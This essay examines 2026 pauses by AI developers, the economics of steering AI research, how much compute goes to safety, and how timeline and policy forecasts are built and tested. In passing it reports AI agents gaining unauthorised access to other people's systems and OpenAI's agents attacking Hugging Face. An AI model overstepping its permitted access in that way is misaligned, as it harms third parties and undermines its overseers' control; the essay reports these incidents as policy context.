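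Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal does address the problem of holding back alone. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards, and that its September pause hurt it competitively. OpenAI offered to publish its own perplexity scores, which it could do without waiting for an agreement.

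### Why the companies held back

Security and liability concerns best explain OpenAI's summer and autumn pauses. The pauses followed unauthorised access to other people's systems, which can lead to lawsuits and criminal investigations. Ethical concern may have contributed, but OpenAI had strong reasons to pause without it.

Security is also the most plausible main reason for Anthropic's pretraining delay. The company named theft of its model weights as a concern before the delay became a public example of restraint, and it is working to reduce that risk. Protecting the weights also serves its commercial interest, because they are among its most valuable assets. A shortage of compute may have reduced the commercial loss from waiting, since chips not needed for pretraining can be used to serve customers.

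Critics suspect a different commercial motive, that Anthropic wants rules to protect it from competitors. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford tests and waiting periods more easily than a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. It also points to a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state safety rules, whereas Amodei's November essay says that states should be free to go further. Amodei responded to the general charge in Fortune (2026), saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue. Such exemptions help small developers but not one that is about to reach the frontier.

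The 14-day wait is the step that ethics explains best. No incident required it, it has no obvious security benefit, and it slows Anthropic somewhat. But the company loses very little by waiting, and the wait supports a law it wants, so this is weak evidence of how much the company would sacrifice.

| Delay in 2026 | Length | Most likely main reason | Research time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's release of Mythos | About 4 months | Security against misuse | Probably little |
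| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks for some training | Security and liability | Up to 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's August pause | Several weeks for riskier training | Security and liability | Unknown |
| OpenAI's September pause | Not disclosed | Security and liability | Unknown |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably 2 months at most | Security and liability | Probably little |
| Meta's Muse | Not disclosed | Security | Unknown |
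| Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | Security | Less than the full delay |
| Anthropic's wait before research use | 14 days per model | Ethics, and support for a law | 1 to 7 days per model |

Adding up these delays doesn't show how far they set back the frontier. The companies' pauses overlapped, and a different company typically takes the lead about every seven weeks, so even a six-week delay at one company might not change when anyone first reaches a given level. If it did set the frontier back six weeks, the frontier would be 1.6 points lower on Epoch AI's index at its usual pace, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

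The index had shown no slowdown by November, when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set the index's record. Anthropic had finished pretraining that model before the delay began, so any effect of the delay will appear in 2027 at the earliest.

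## What steers AI toward some uses and away from others

Anthropic is moving more than 100 engineers to safety work while it delays its next pretraining run. The reassignment changes the direction of its research, possibly more than the delay changes the pace. Most decisions about research direction have little to do with safety, because companies mainly assign researchers to work they expect to be profitable.

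### Directed technical change

Economists call the theory of these choices directed technical change. Daron Acemoglu developed its modern form around 2000, and in 2012 he and three colleagues applied it to clean and dirty energy. In their model, companies compare the profit from improving two kinds of product. If research is equally likely to succeed in both,

return₁/return₂ = (p₁/p₂)^(1/(1−α)) · (L₁/L₂) · (A₁/A₂).

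*p* is the price of each product, *L* is the labour employed in its sector, which measures the size of the market for improvements, and *A* is existing know-how. The exponent depends on α, the share of machines in production costs. A higher price makes an improvement more valuable, a larger market gives it more users, and more know-how gives researchers more to build on.

As know-how builds up in one direction, its products get cheaper, which lowers the return to improving them. But if buyers switch easily between these products and the alternatives, the cheaper products also gain a larger market, which raises the return. Suppose that software that replaces office workers has twice the know-how of software that assists them. Let α be one third and the elasticity of substitution 4, so that a 1% fall in relative price raises relative sales by 4%. Compared with replacement software, assistive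 software's higher price doubles the return to research, its smaller market cuts the return to a quarter, and its smaller stock of know-how halves it. Research on assistive software therefore earns a quarter as much overall, and every profit-seeking company works on replacement.

A subsidy can reverse this. If know-how grows 20% a year in the direction companies choose and stands still in the other, the figures at the start of each year are:

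| Year | Assistive know-how | Replacement know-how | Relative return to assistive research | Subsidy must multiply the return by at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 2.00 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 2.00 | 1.07 | No subsidy needed |

After four years the government can stop paying, and companies will keep working on assistive software because it has become more profitable. If the government stops after three years, research returns to replacement and the gap widens again.

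A temporary subsidy can permanently change the direction of research only if the products are substitutes. When buyers need both, as they need both an engine and brakes in a car, progress in one makes the other relatively scarce and draws research to whichever lags, so the subsidy has no lasting effect on direction.

### Fuel prices and car patents

Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from the car industry. In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezlepretre and colleagues used patent data from 80 countries to follow about 3,400 companies and inventors, separating clean patents, such as those for electric and hybrid cars, from dirty ones for combustion engines.

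Carmakers sell in different countries, so a higher fuel tax in one country affects some of them more than others. The economists therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each company, based on where it had sought patents in earlier years. When that price was 10% higher, the company produced about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. No single carmaker can do much to change fuel prices, so the prices probably caused the change in patents rather than the reverse. Governments that tax fuel heavily may also subsidise clean research, but the study controls for such subsidies.

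Companies also went on to produce more clean patents if they already had more of them, or if their inventors worked in countries that did. Combustion engines' large head start in know-how therefore slowed the switch to clean technology. In the study's simulations, fuel prices had to rise 40% above their 2005 level for clean know-how to overtake dirty within 15 years.

### Governments as customers

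Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found a similar effect in AI itself. They studied Chinese facial-recognition companies, which can get surveillance video for training when they work for the police. Police forces differ in how many cameras they have, so some contracts bring more data than others. The economists compared companies' software releases before and after they won a contract. Companies with data-rich contracts went on to release substantially more commercial software than those with data-poor ones. Both groups had won police business, so revenue and prestige don't easily explain the difference. More likely, the companies reused the data, and the algorithms trained on it, in commercial products.

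In a related paper with Andrew Kao, the same economists found that local police bought more facial recognition after political unrest. They used the weather, which affects whether people protest, to check that unrest was the cause. Companies released about 49% more software in the two years after winning a contract than before, so government demand seems to have increased this kind of AI without crowding out commercial work. The estimates are based on the number of software products, though, so they don't measure how much the technology improved. The finding may also apply less to frontier language models, which depend less on data that only the state holds.

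American developers have moved toward military work since 2024. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that OpenAI removed a ban on military use from its policy in January 2024. Meta offered its Llama models to national security agencies that November, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance uses in February 2025. The institute connects these changes to government support for AI companies and the rivalry with China. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the companies' leaders may instead have changed their minds about China. The changes also don't show how much research effort the companies then put into military uses.

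### Why coding attracts so much effort

Coding is the clearest example of a large market attracting frontier AI development. Much of Anthropic's revenue growth comes from businesses that use its Claude models to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier.

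Anthropic also benefits from using coding agents itself. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company's business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. A better coding agent earns revenue and speeds up Anthropic's own research, while a better tool for nurses mostly earns revenue.

Code is also cheap to check. In reinforcement learning, a person or program has to grade each of the model's attempts. If training took a million attempts, grading them would cost $1,000 with a program that charged a tenth of a cent each, but $50 million with a lawyer who spent ten minutes on each at $300 an hour. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei used the term "verifier's law" for the idea that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In the formula above, cheap checking makes research more likely to succeed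 for a given budget, which can outweigh the larger market for another use.

AI developers can sell coding tools, use them in their own work and check the results easily, so rapid progress in coding can't show which of these factors matters most. Mathematics is a useful comparison because few customers pay for it directly. Its rapid progress suggests that easy checking has a strong effect of its own, although developers also value mathematics as a way to train general reasoning. If models learn to grade essays or legal advice reliably, developers will probably put more effort into those fields too.

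Scarce compute also steers research toward efficiency, because it makes saving compute more valuable. Anthropic says a task costs about 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, owing to a lower price and greater efficiency, Tom's Hardware reports. DeepSeek's development of efficient methods under export controls is a similar case.

### How developers divide their compute

A company's use of compute is better evidence of its priorities than its announcements are. Anthropic spent at most 44% of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Because it was short of capacity for customers, it could have sold them some of the rest. Gan infers that Anthropic values compute more for research than for the revenue it would earn from customers, partly because research keeps the company ahead of rivals.

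Other developers haven't necessarily moved in the same direction. In the estimates that Gan collects, research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but about half in 2025. The later figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which estimates how five leading developers use their compute. Different methods could explain part of the fall, but serving a very large number of users also takes a lot of compute.

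Safety research gets a small share of compute. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate compute, and gave Anthropic's figures for one week in July. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety received about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI systems drove. If research and development uses two thirds of Anthropic's compute, safety gets about 4% of the total.

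Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on people than on compute. The company labelled the work on a best-effort basis, so a somewhat different definition of safety could change the result considerably.

These shares are far below what some researchers have asked for. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for work on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Because the promise covered a fixed quantity, it would become a smaller share of the company's compute as the total grew. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of its current compute will be less than 1% of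 its total three years later.

Counting published papers would overstate safety's share of AI companies' research. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* points out that companies publish very little of their work on making frontier models more capable.

### Does the market favour replacing workers?

Acemoglu argues that companies put too much effort into AI that replaces workers and too little into AI that makes them more useful. He is particularly concerned about what he and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation, which is just good enough to replace a worker but hardly raises productivity. The employer saves a little money but doesn't account for the harm to the worker and the public. He also blames the industry's ambition to match human intelligence, which leads researchers to judge AI by whether it can do what people already do.

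Taxes are another part of his argument. In 2020 Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5–33.5%, but equipment and software at only about 5%. Suppose that taxes take 25% of what an employer pays for labour and 5% of what it pays for software. Replacing a $100 worker with $90 of software saves the employer $10. But society spends more on the same work, because the software uses $85.50 of resources and the worker was willing to do the job for $75 after tax.

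Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reply that automating one person's task often makes another person more productive. Drivers of London's black cabs have to memorise the city's streets, which usually takes years. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which made it less valuable but let many people who had never learned the streets work as private-hire drivers. If researchers had aimed only to help the existing drivers, most of these gains might not have happened. A study of customer support by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond lends some support to this argument. An AI assistant that suggested answers helped staff resolve about 15% more problems an hour, and less experienced staff gained the most.

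The tax argument is sound, but it is stronger evidence about the software that companies buy than about the research that AI developers do. Nobody has yet published a test for AI as good as the one for cars. Such a test would compare AI developers whose customers face different taxes on labour. General-purpose models also weaken the link between research and use, because the same model can help a clerk write letters or replace the clerk, and the employer often decides which. Developers have more influence when they train agents to finish long tasks alone, since an agent that needs no supervision is easier to use as a replacement for a worker.

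### Advancing protective technologies first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that society try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. This approach, called differential technology development, means speeding up technologies that reduce danger and slowing those that increase it. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues divided the technologies that reduce danger into three groups. Safety technologies, such as better monitoring of AI agents, make a dangerous technology less likely to cause harm. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines or software that repairs security flaws, protect against its effects. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. For example, a narrow model for designing drugs could replace a general one that could also help design weapons.

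The theory of directed technical change helps show which kinds of safety markets will provide on their own. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't delete their files, so this kind of safety becomes more valuable as models become more capable. Preventing a catastrophe mostly benefits people who aren't customers, so companies will do too little of it however capable their models become, and funding for that work would have to be ongoing. A temporary subsidy has a better chance of lasting success when a safer design can substitute for a riskier one, because the safer design can keep its lead once it overtakes the other.

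The main objection is that safety research often makes models more capable too. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it to make AI do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into commercial products such as ChatGPT. Defensive tools can have the same problem, because a model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

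Safety is also difficult to measure separately from general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

Differential technology development allows for safety research that also speeds up dangerous systems, as long as the research adds more protection than the speed-up takes away. Suppose a project advances safety research by six months but brings dangerous systems forward by two. Safety is still four months further ahead when those systems arrive. If the project brought them forward by eight months, it would make things worse.

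Gan's model suggests that safety work does little harm if it advances capability only modestly. In one scenario, each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.5% by taking compute from customers speeds up capability research by only about 2%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58.7%, compared with 58.1% if safety work had no effect on capability.

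A regulator that knew about the side effect in advance could lower the risk further, to about 53%, because the faster research would leave room to shift more compute to safety without missing deadlines or exceeding the limit on lost services. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works. The spillover of one fifth is also an assumption, and the spillover from reinforcement learning from human feedback may have been much larger.

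Some kinds of safety work probably add much more to a model's capabilities than others. Protecting model weights from theft or controlling which systems an agent can reach does little to make a model more capable. Training a model to follow complicated instructions reliably makes it safer and more useful, so companies already have a commercial reason to pay for it. Public money for safety would therefore change the direction of research most if it went to work like protecting weights and controlling agents' access.

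## Using these models to forecast policies and their effects

A forecast about AI policy combines a prediction of what a rule would do if a government adopted it with a prediction of whether any government will. If a forecaster thinks a national moratorium would set world computing capacity back by eight months, and gives the moratorium a 5% chance of being adopted, the expected delay is 12 days. Reporting the two predictions separately is better, because that average describes neither outcome. They also need different evidence, because a model of AI research provides little information about how legislators will vote.

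### How the AI Futures Model produces dates

*AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to forecast the dates of AI milestones from compute, research labour and automation. It follows one leading developer through three stages. In the first, AI takes over programming until the company has an Automated Coder, an AI it would rather keep than all its human programmers. In the second, AI catches up with the best people in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers.

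The model takes projected growth paths for compute and human staff as inputs. Together with AI's own labour and research taste, these determine how fast software improves, with diminishing returns. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute. More effective compute produces more capable AI, which then does more of the research.

The full model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces it to eight, which makes the loop easier to see:

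dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v · ln(CS/E)))

*S* is software efficiency, *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of all tasks doubles the human labour available for each of the others. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and β again allows for ideas becoming harder to find. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* determines how quickly further gains in effective compute automate the rest.

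METR puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. At the midpoint, going from 50% to 99% automation takes a 490,000-fold increase in effective compute. Assuming software efficiency improves fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that constant rate, the increase would take about five years, or 2.7 to 7.5 years across the range for 1/v. The full simulation adds the speed-up from automation and a slowdown in compute growth after 2029, and its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

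METR calls these parameter values educated guesses, and the model can't be tested on earlier years because AI did little research before 2025. The full model depends just as heavily on judgement. Its original version defined an Automated Coder by the length of task it could complete. According to METR, changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of that length is easier than the last, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

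Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to place the milestone. One extrapolates developers' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, the wait is

d · log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)),

where *U₀* is uplift today and *U\** the uplift at which the company no longer needs human programmers. Kokotajlo's median values are in the top row, and each row below changes one of them:

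| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |

The uncertain threshold matters much less here than for time horizons. The current uplift matters more, and the evidence on its size is poor. The lowest estimate comes from a METR trial that probably understated the benefit, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4x in April.

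Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because he got nearly the same date from uplift, revenue and time horizons. However, he chose the parameters for all three, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also adjust the results by hand. For example, Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

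### Where a policy enters the model

A cap on chips lowers *C*, an immigration rule changes *L*, and a ban on using the newest models for research lowers *f*, because the company must rely on less capable AI. The August version also simulates the leading model's training run, so it is better suited to testing rules that take compute away from developers.

A simplified calculation shows how much a policy's forecast effect still depends on assumptions about software progress. Suppose a rule cuts compute growth from 2.6-fold to 1.6-fold a year, which is half the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If software keeps improving fivefold a year, going from 50% to 99% automation takes 6.3 years instead of 5.1, a delay of about one year. If software progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, as it does in the central version of Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, the transition takes 10.2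 years, a delay of about five.

Some policies are hard to represent in the AI Futures Model. A ban on releasing a new system would reduce revenue and perhaps investment, but compute growth in the model is an input that doesn't respond to revenue. Epoch AI's GATE model does include the choice of how much to invest. The AI Futures Model also follows only one leading project, so it can't show whether a rival would overtake a company slowed by a rule. And someone has to translate a rule's legal text into changes to the inputs, which means guessing how many companies will find exemptions or evade the rule.

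Since August, the team's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This provides a clear baseline for estimating the effect of a rule. But the published dates leave out the effects of laws and voluntary pauses, so they are not predictions of what will happen.

### Trend lines and expert panels

Trend extrapolation needs far fewer assumptions. If the time horizon at 80% success keeps doubling every four months from its four hours in early 2026, it will reach a working month, about 167 hours, in late 2027. But this date doesn't show when AI will be able to replace programmers, because the necessary horizon is uncertain. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be required. Going from one to the other would take about ten more doublings, or about three and a half years at the same rate.

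A trend line also has no inputs that a policy could change. It can later serve as a baseline for measuring a policy's effect, but only if the trend would have continued without the policy.

Expert panels can consider politics, company behaviour and other factors that equations leave out. Their record on AI is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments). Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. For AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

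Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the algorithm. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship with their views about long-term risk, so short-term accuracy is little help in deciding whose forecasts about the 2040s to believe.

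Forecasters on more recent panels still disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, median forecasts of progress were low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark by 2030. Reporting only the median can obscure a split between two groups with different models of what drives progress.

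### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

The difference between a panel's forecasts with and without a policy can be a very poor estimate of the policy's effect, even when both forecasts are correct.

Suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow, with equal probability, and we want to forecast a milestone such as full automation of coding by 2030. Legislators respond to the progress they see, so a law to restrain AI is more likely to pass if progress is fast.

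| | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of the milestone without the law | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of the milestone with the law | 50% | 10% |

The law passes in 40% of all cases, and three quarters of those are fast worlds. The chance of the milestone, given that the law passes, is therefore

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%.

Only a third of the cases without the law are fast worlds, so the chance there is

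⅓ × 70% + ⅔ × 20% ≈ 37%.

Good forecasters would report exactly these numbers, even though the law makes the milestone less likely in both worlds. If a government imposed the law whatever the pace of progress, the chance would be 30%, compared with 45% if it never did, a cut of 15 percentage points. The conditional forecasts don't show this effect because passing the law is a sign of fast progress. A reader who took the difference between them for the law's effect would wrongly conclude that it slightly speeds up AI.

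The same caution applies to forecasts that depend on the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The institute says this comparison only partly shows how much risk rapid progress adds. Progress might be rapid because rules are weak or companies are reckless, and either would raise the risk at any pace.

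### Questions that reduce the error

The most direct remedy is to ask forecasters about fast and slow worlds separately. They would then report a fall from 70% to 50% in one and from 20% to 10% in the other. Weighting each world by its overall probability of one half gives the correct fall from 45% to 30%.

For this to work, the question has to define the fast and slow worlds by something measured before the decision, such as the best score on Epoch AI's index on the day of the vote. If it used the score two years later, a law that slowed development would have moved some worlds from the fast group to the slow one, and the comparison would miss that part of the law's effect. One score is also unlikely to be enough, because legislators may be responding to a recent accident or a change of government, either of which could affect development directly.

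Forecasters might also ask about decisions that could easily have gone the other way, such as by comparing a world in which a bill passes by one vote with one in which it fails by one vote. These two worlds should be much more alike than worlds with and without the law are in general. But the estimate applies only to close votes. If three quarters of close votes happen in fast worlds, the estimated effect in the example is 17.5 points instead of 15.

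A questioner could also ask forecasters to imagine that a lottery decides whether the law takes effect. This describes the right comparison, but nobody can check the answer because the lottery is imaginary. Ordinary conditional questions have a milder version of this problem, because only one of the two conditions can come true and the forecast for the other is never scored. Panels can partly make up for this by asking about many similar state laws, some of which will pass.

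### Forecasting which policies governments adopt

Predicting whether governments will adopt a policy requires a model of politics. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments adopt new policies when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready and the political mood is favourable. These conditions coincide only briefly, so policy often stays the same for years and then changes within weeks.

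A simple model might start with a 40% chance of a serious AI incident in a given year, and use these chances that a binding national rule follows:

| Government's attitude | After an incident | Without one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours regulation | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| Opposes regulation | 10% | 2% | 5% |

In this example, an election that changes the government matters as much as an incident. If faster progress raised the chance of an incident to 70%, the overall chances would rise to 38% and 8%. This is how laws become more common in fast worlds, as in the earlier example. Public opinion affects both elections and how strongly politicians react to an incident. Lobbying can make a binding rule less likely or turn it into a voluntary agreement for companies.

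Forecasters rely on structured judgement for these probabilities because there have been too few national AI rules to estimate them from data. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts spent three hours estimating the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. Their average was 34%, assuming that such a system is first developed in the United States by 2035. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

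Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* describes a two-day workshop in 2023 that combined scenarios with numerical forecasts to compare policies. The workshop took place soon after an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development had collected over 25,000 signatures in five weeks. No leading developer paused in response, so visible support for a policy may be weak evidence that it will be adopted when the people who decide oppose it.

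### How 2026 tested these forecasts

The clearest test of policy forecasts was unplanned. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2030. If the monthly chance is constant, these figures imply that it is only 1–2%.

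Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, this was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model. The order didn't count for the panel's question because Anthropic had already released the models. A few weeks later, the government decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *AISN #76*. Whether that restriction counts depends on whether the government ordered it or OpenAI accepted it voluntarily.

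Panellists on both sides gave reasons that were partly right. Those who expected early action had pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected late action had argued that governments usually regulate the use of a technology rather than its release. The first group was closer on timing, and the second was closer on the form of the intervention.

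The order also exposes a weakness in the simple model of adoption. This administration opposed AI regulation, and Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* describes a system of advance permission for releases as the opposite of the administration's earlier rhetoric. But the government could act against Anthropic without a new law by using its existing power over exports. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days. Executive action under existing powers can come much faster than legislation and end just as quickly, so forecasters should estimate the two separately.

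Events from July to September fit the model better. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, over 1,000 employees called for tools to pace development, and the result in September was a voluntary accord. The government opposed binding limits on the speed of development and did not impose one even after a serious incident.

Public opinion has been harder to forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 participants, most of them with some experience in AI, expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%. But in November 2026, candidates who promised to restrict data centres won important state offices. Voters who object to noise or higher electricity bills may never mention AI in a survey about national problems, so opinion on local effects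 is probably a better guide to rules on data centres. The market fell that week, which may mean the result surprised investors too.

### The record of accelerant forecasts

AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of accelerating AI progress. In it, AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

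The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concern compute, which was mostly on schedule, so weighting them all equally raises the average pace to 75%. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the range at 70–90%. The authors graded their own work, but they publish the predictions and outcomes for others to check.

The individual results are more informative than the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap was two months at most. China also merged its AI projects by mid-2026 in the scenario, and there is no sign that this has happened.

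At the start of 2026, AI was contributing less to research than AI 2027 had predicted, mainly because the scenario had overestimated that contribution when it was written. AI may since have caught up with the forecast. AI 2027 predicted that AI would speed up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, and METR's October figures imply a factor of about 1.7 at Anthropic, with a range that includes 1.9. The two measures differ somewhat, so this is only rough evidence that AI has caught up.

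The model behind the scenario had more serious faults. When Kokotajlo and colleagues rebuilt it in December 2025, their median date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller estimated effect of early automation, which the old model had overstated because it ignored diminishing returns to research and contained a programming error. Another year came from slower growth in compute and staff, another from including the compute that experiments need, and the rest from updated parameters. Most of the correction came from limits that the old model had left out or underestimated.

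The correction may have gone too far. Lifland's own median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032 in December 2025, but by August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its members' medians ranged from 2027 to 2030. A government that planned around either date would have had to change its plans within eight months.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of its main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four still open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that openly available models would fade, matters for policy because the essay's argument about keeping ahead of China depends partly on American companies being able to keep their advances to themselves.

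According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 had the United States limiting chip exports in mid-2024. He correctly predicted an important policy that few people were discussing, but the limits came almost two years earlier than he expected, in October 2022.

### The record of constraint forecasts

Several well-known forecasts of limits on AI development correctly identified a scarce input but overestimated how much it would slow progress. In 2022, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that developers would probably run out of high-quality text for training before 2026. Two years later, the researchers moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, after finding that developers could use more web data and repeat it more often than the researchers had assumed. Meanwhile, companies began training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, which reduced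 their dependence on new human text.

The cost of compute is a second case. In 2018 OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University argued in 2022 that this growth could not last because of cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties. They were right about compute, which has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But the slowdown did not stall capabilities, because better methods and new kinds of training made up for it.

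Power constraints have delayed individual data centres but have not yet stopped the overall growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that power and chip supplies would still allow a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030. Training compute has so far grown fivefold a year, which is consistent with that forecast of continued growth.

Predictions that money would run out have mostly underestimated revenue. Even the 2025 survey's participants, who were unusually optimistic about AI, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year. The total was $30.4 billion. Funding could still limit AI development, however, since the hyperscalers had used up nearly all their surplus cash by late 2026.

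Older forecasts based on the computing power of the brain are often cited as a success for models that focus on compute, and Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their record surprisingly good. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s, which looks much better now than it did then, though nobody can score their predictions until the end of the decade. However, Hans Moravec first predicted 2010 and later changed his date to 2040. Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for a weakly general AI forward, from the early 2040s in early 2022 to the late 2020s about a year later.

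People who forecast constraints often mistakenly treated a scarce input as fixed when companies had billions of dollars at stake in finding more of it or a substitute. That mistake is less likely where there are no good substitutes. In the same 2022 tournament in which forecasters underestimated AI, they were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Experts expected the machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes in 2024, but the machines captured only about 0.01 million. A legal limit can also be harder to get around than a shortage, because companies can pay more for a scarce input but can't pay to exceed a well-enforced cap.

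### When a forecast changes what it predicts

Forecasts can influence the people whose decisions they predict. Vice-President Vance said in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. If a warning of rapid progress leads a government to slow development, the warning may later look wrong because the government acted on it.

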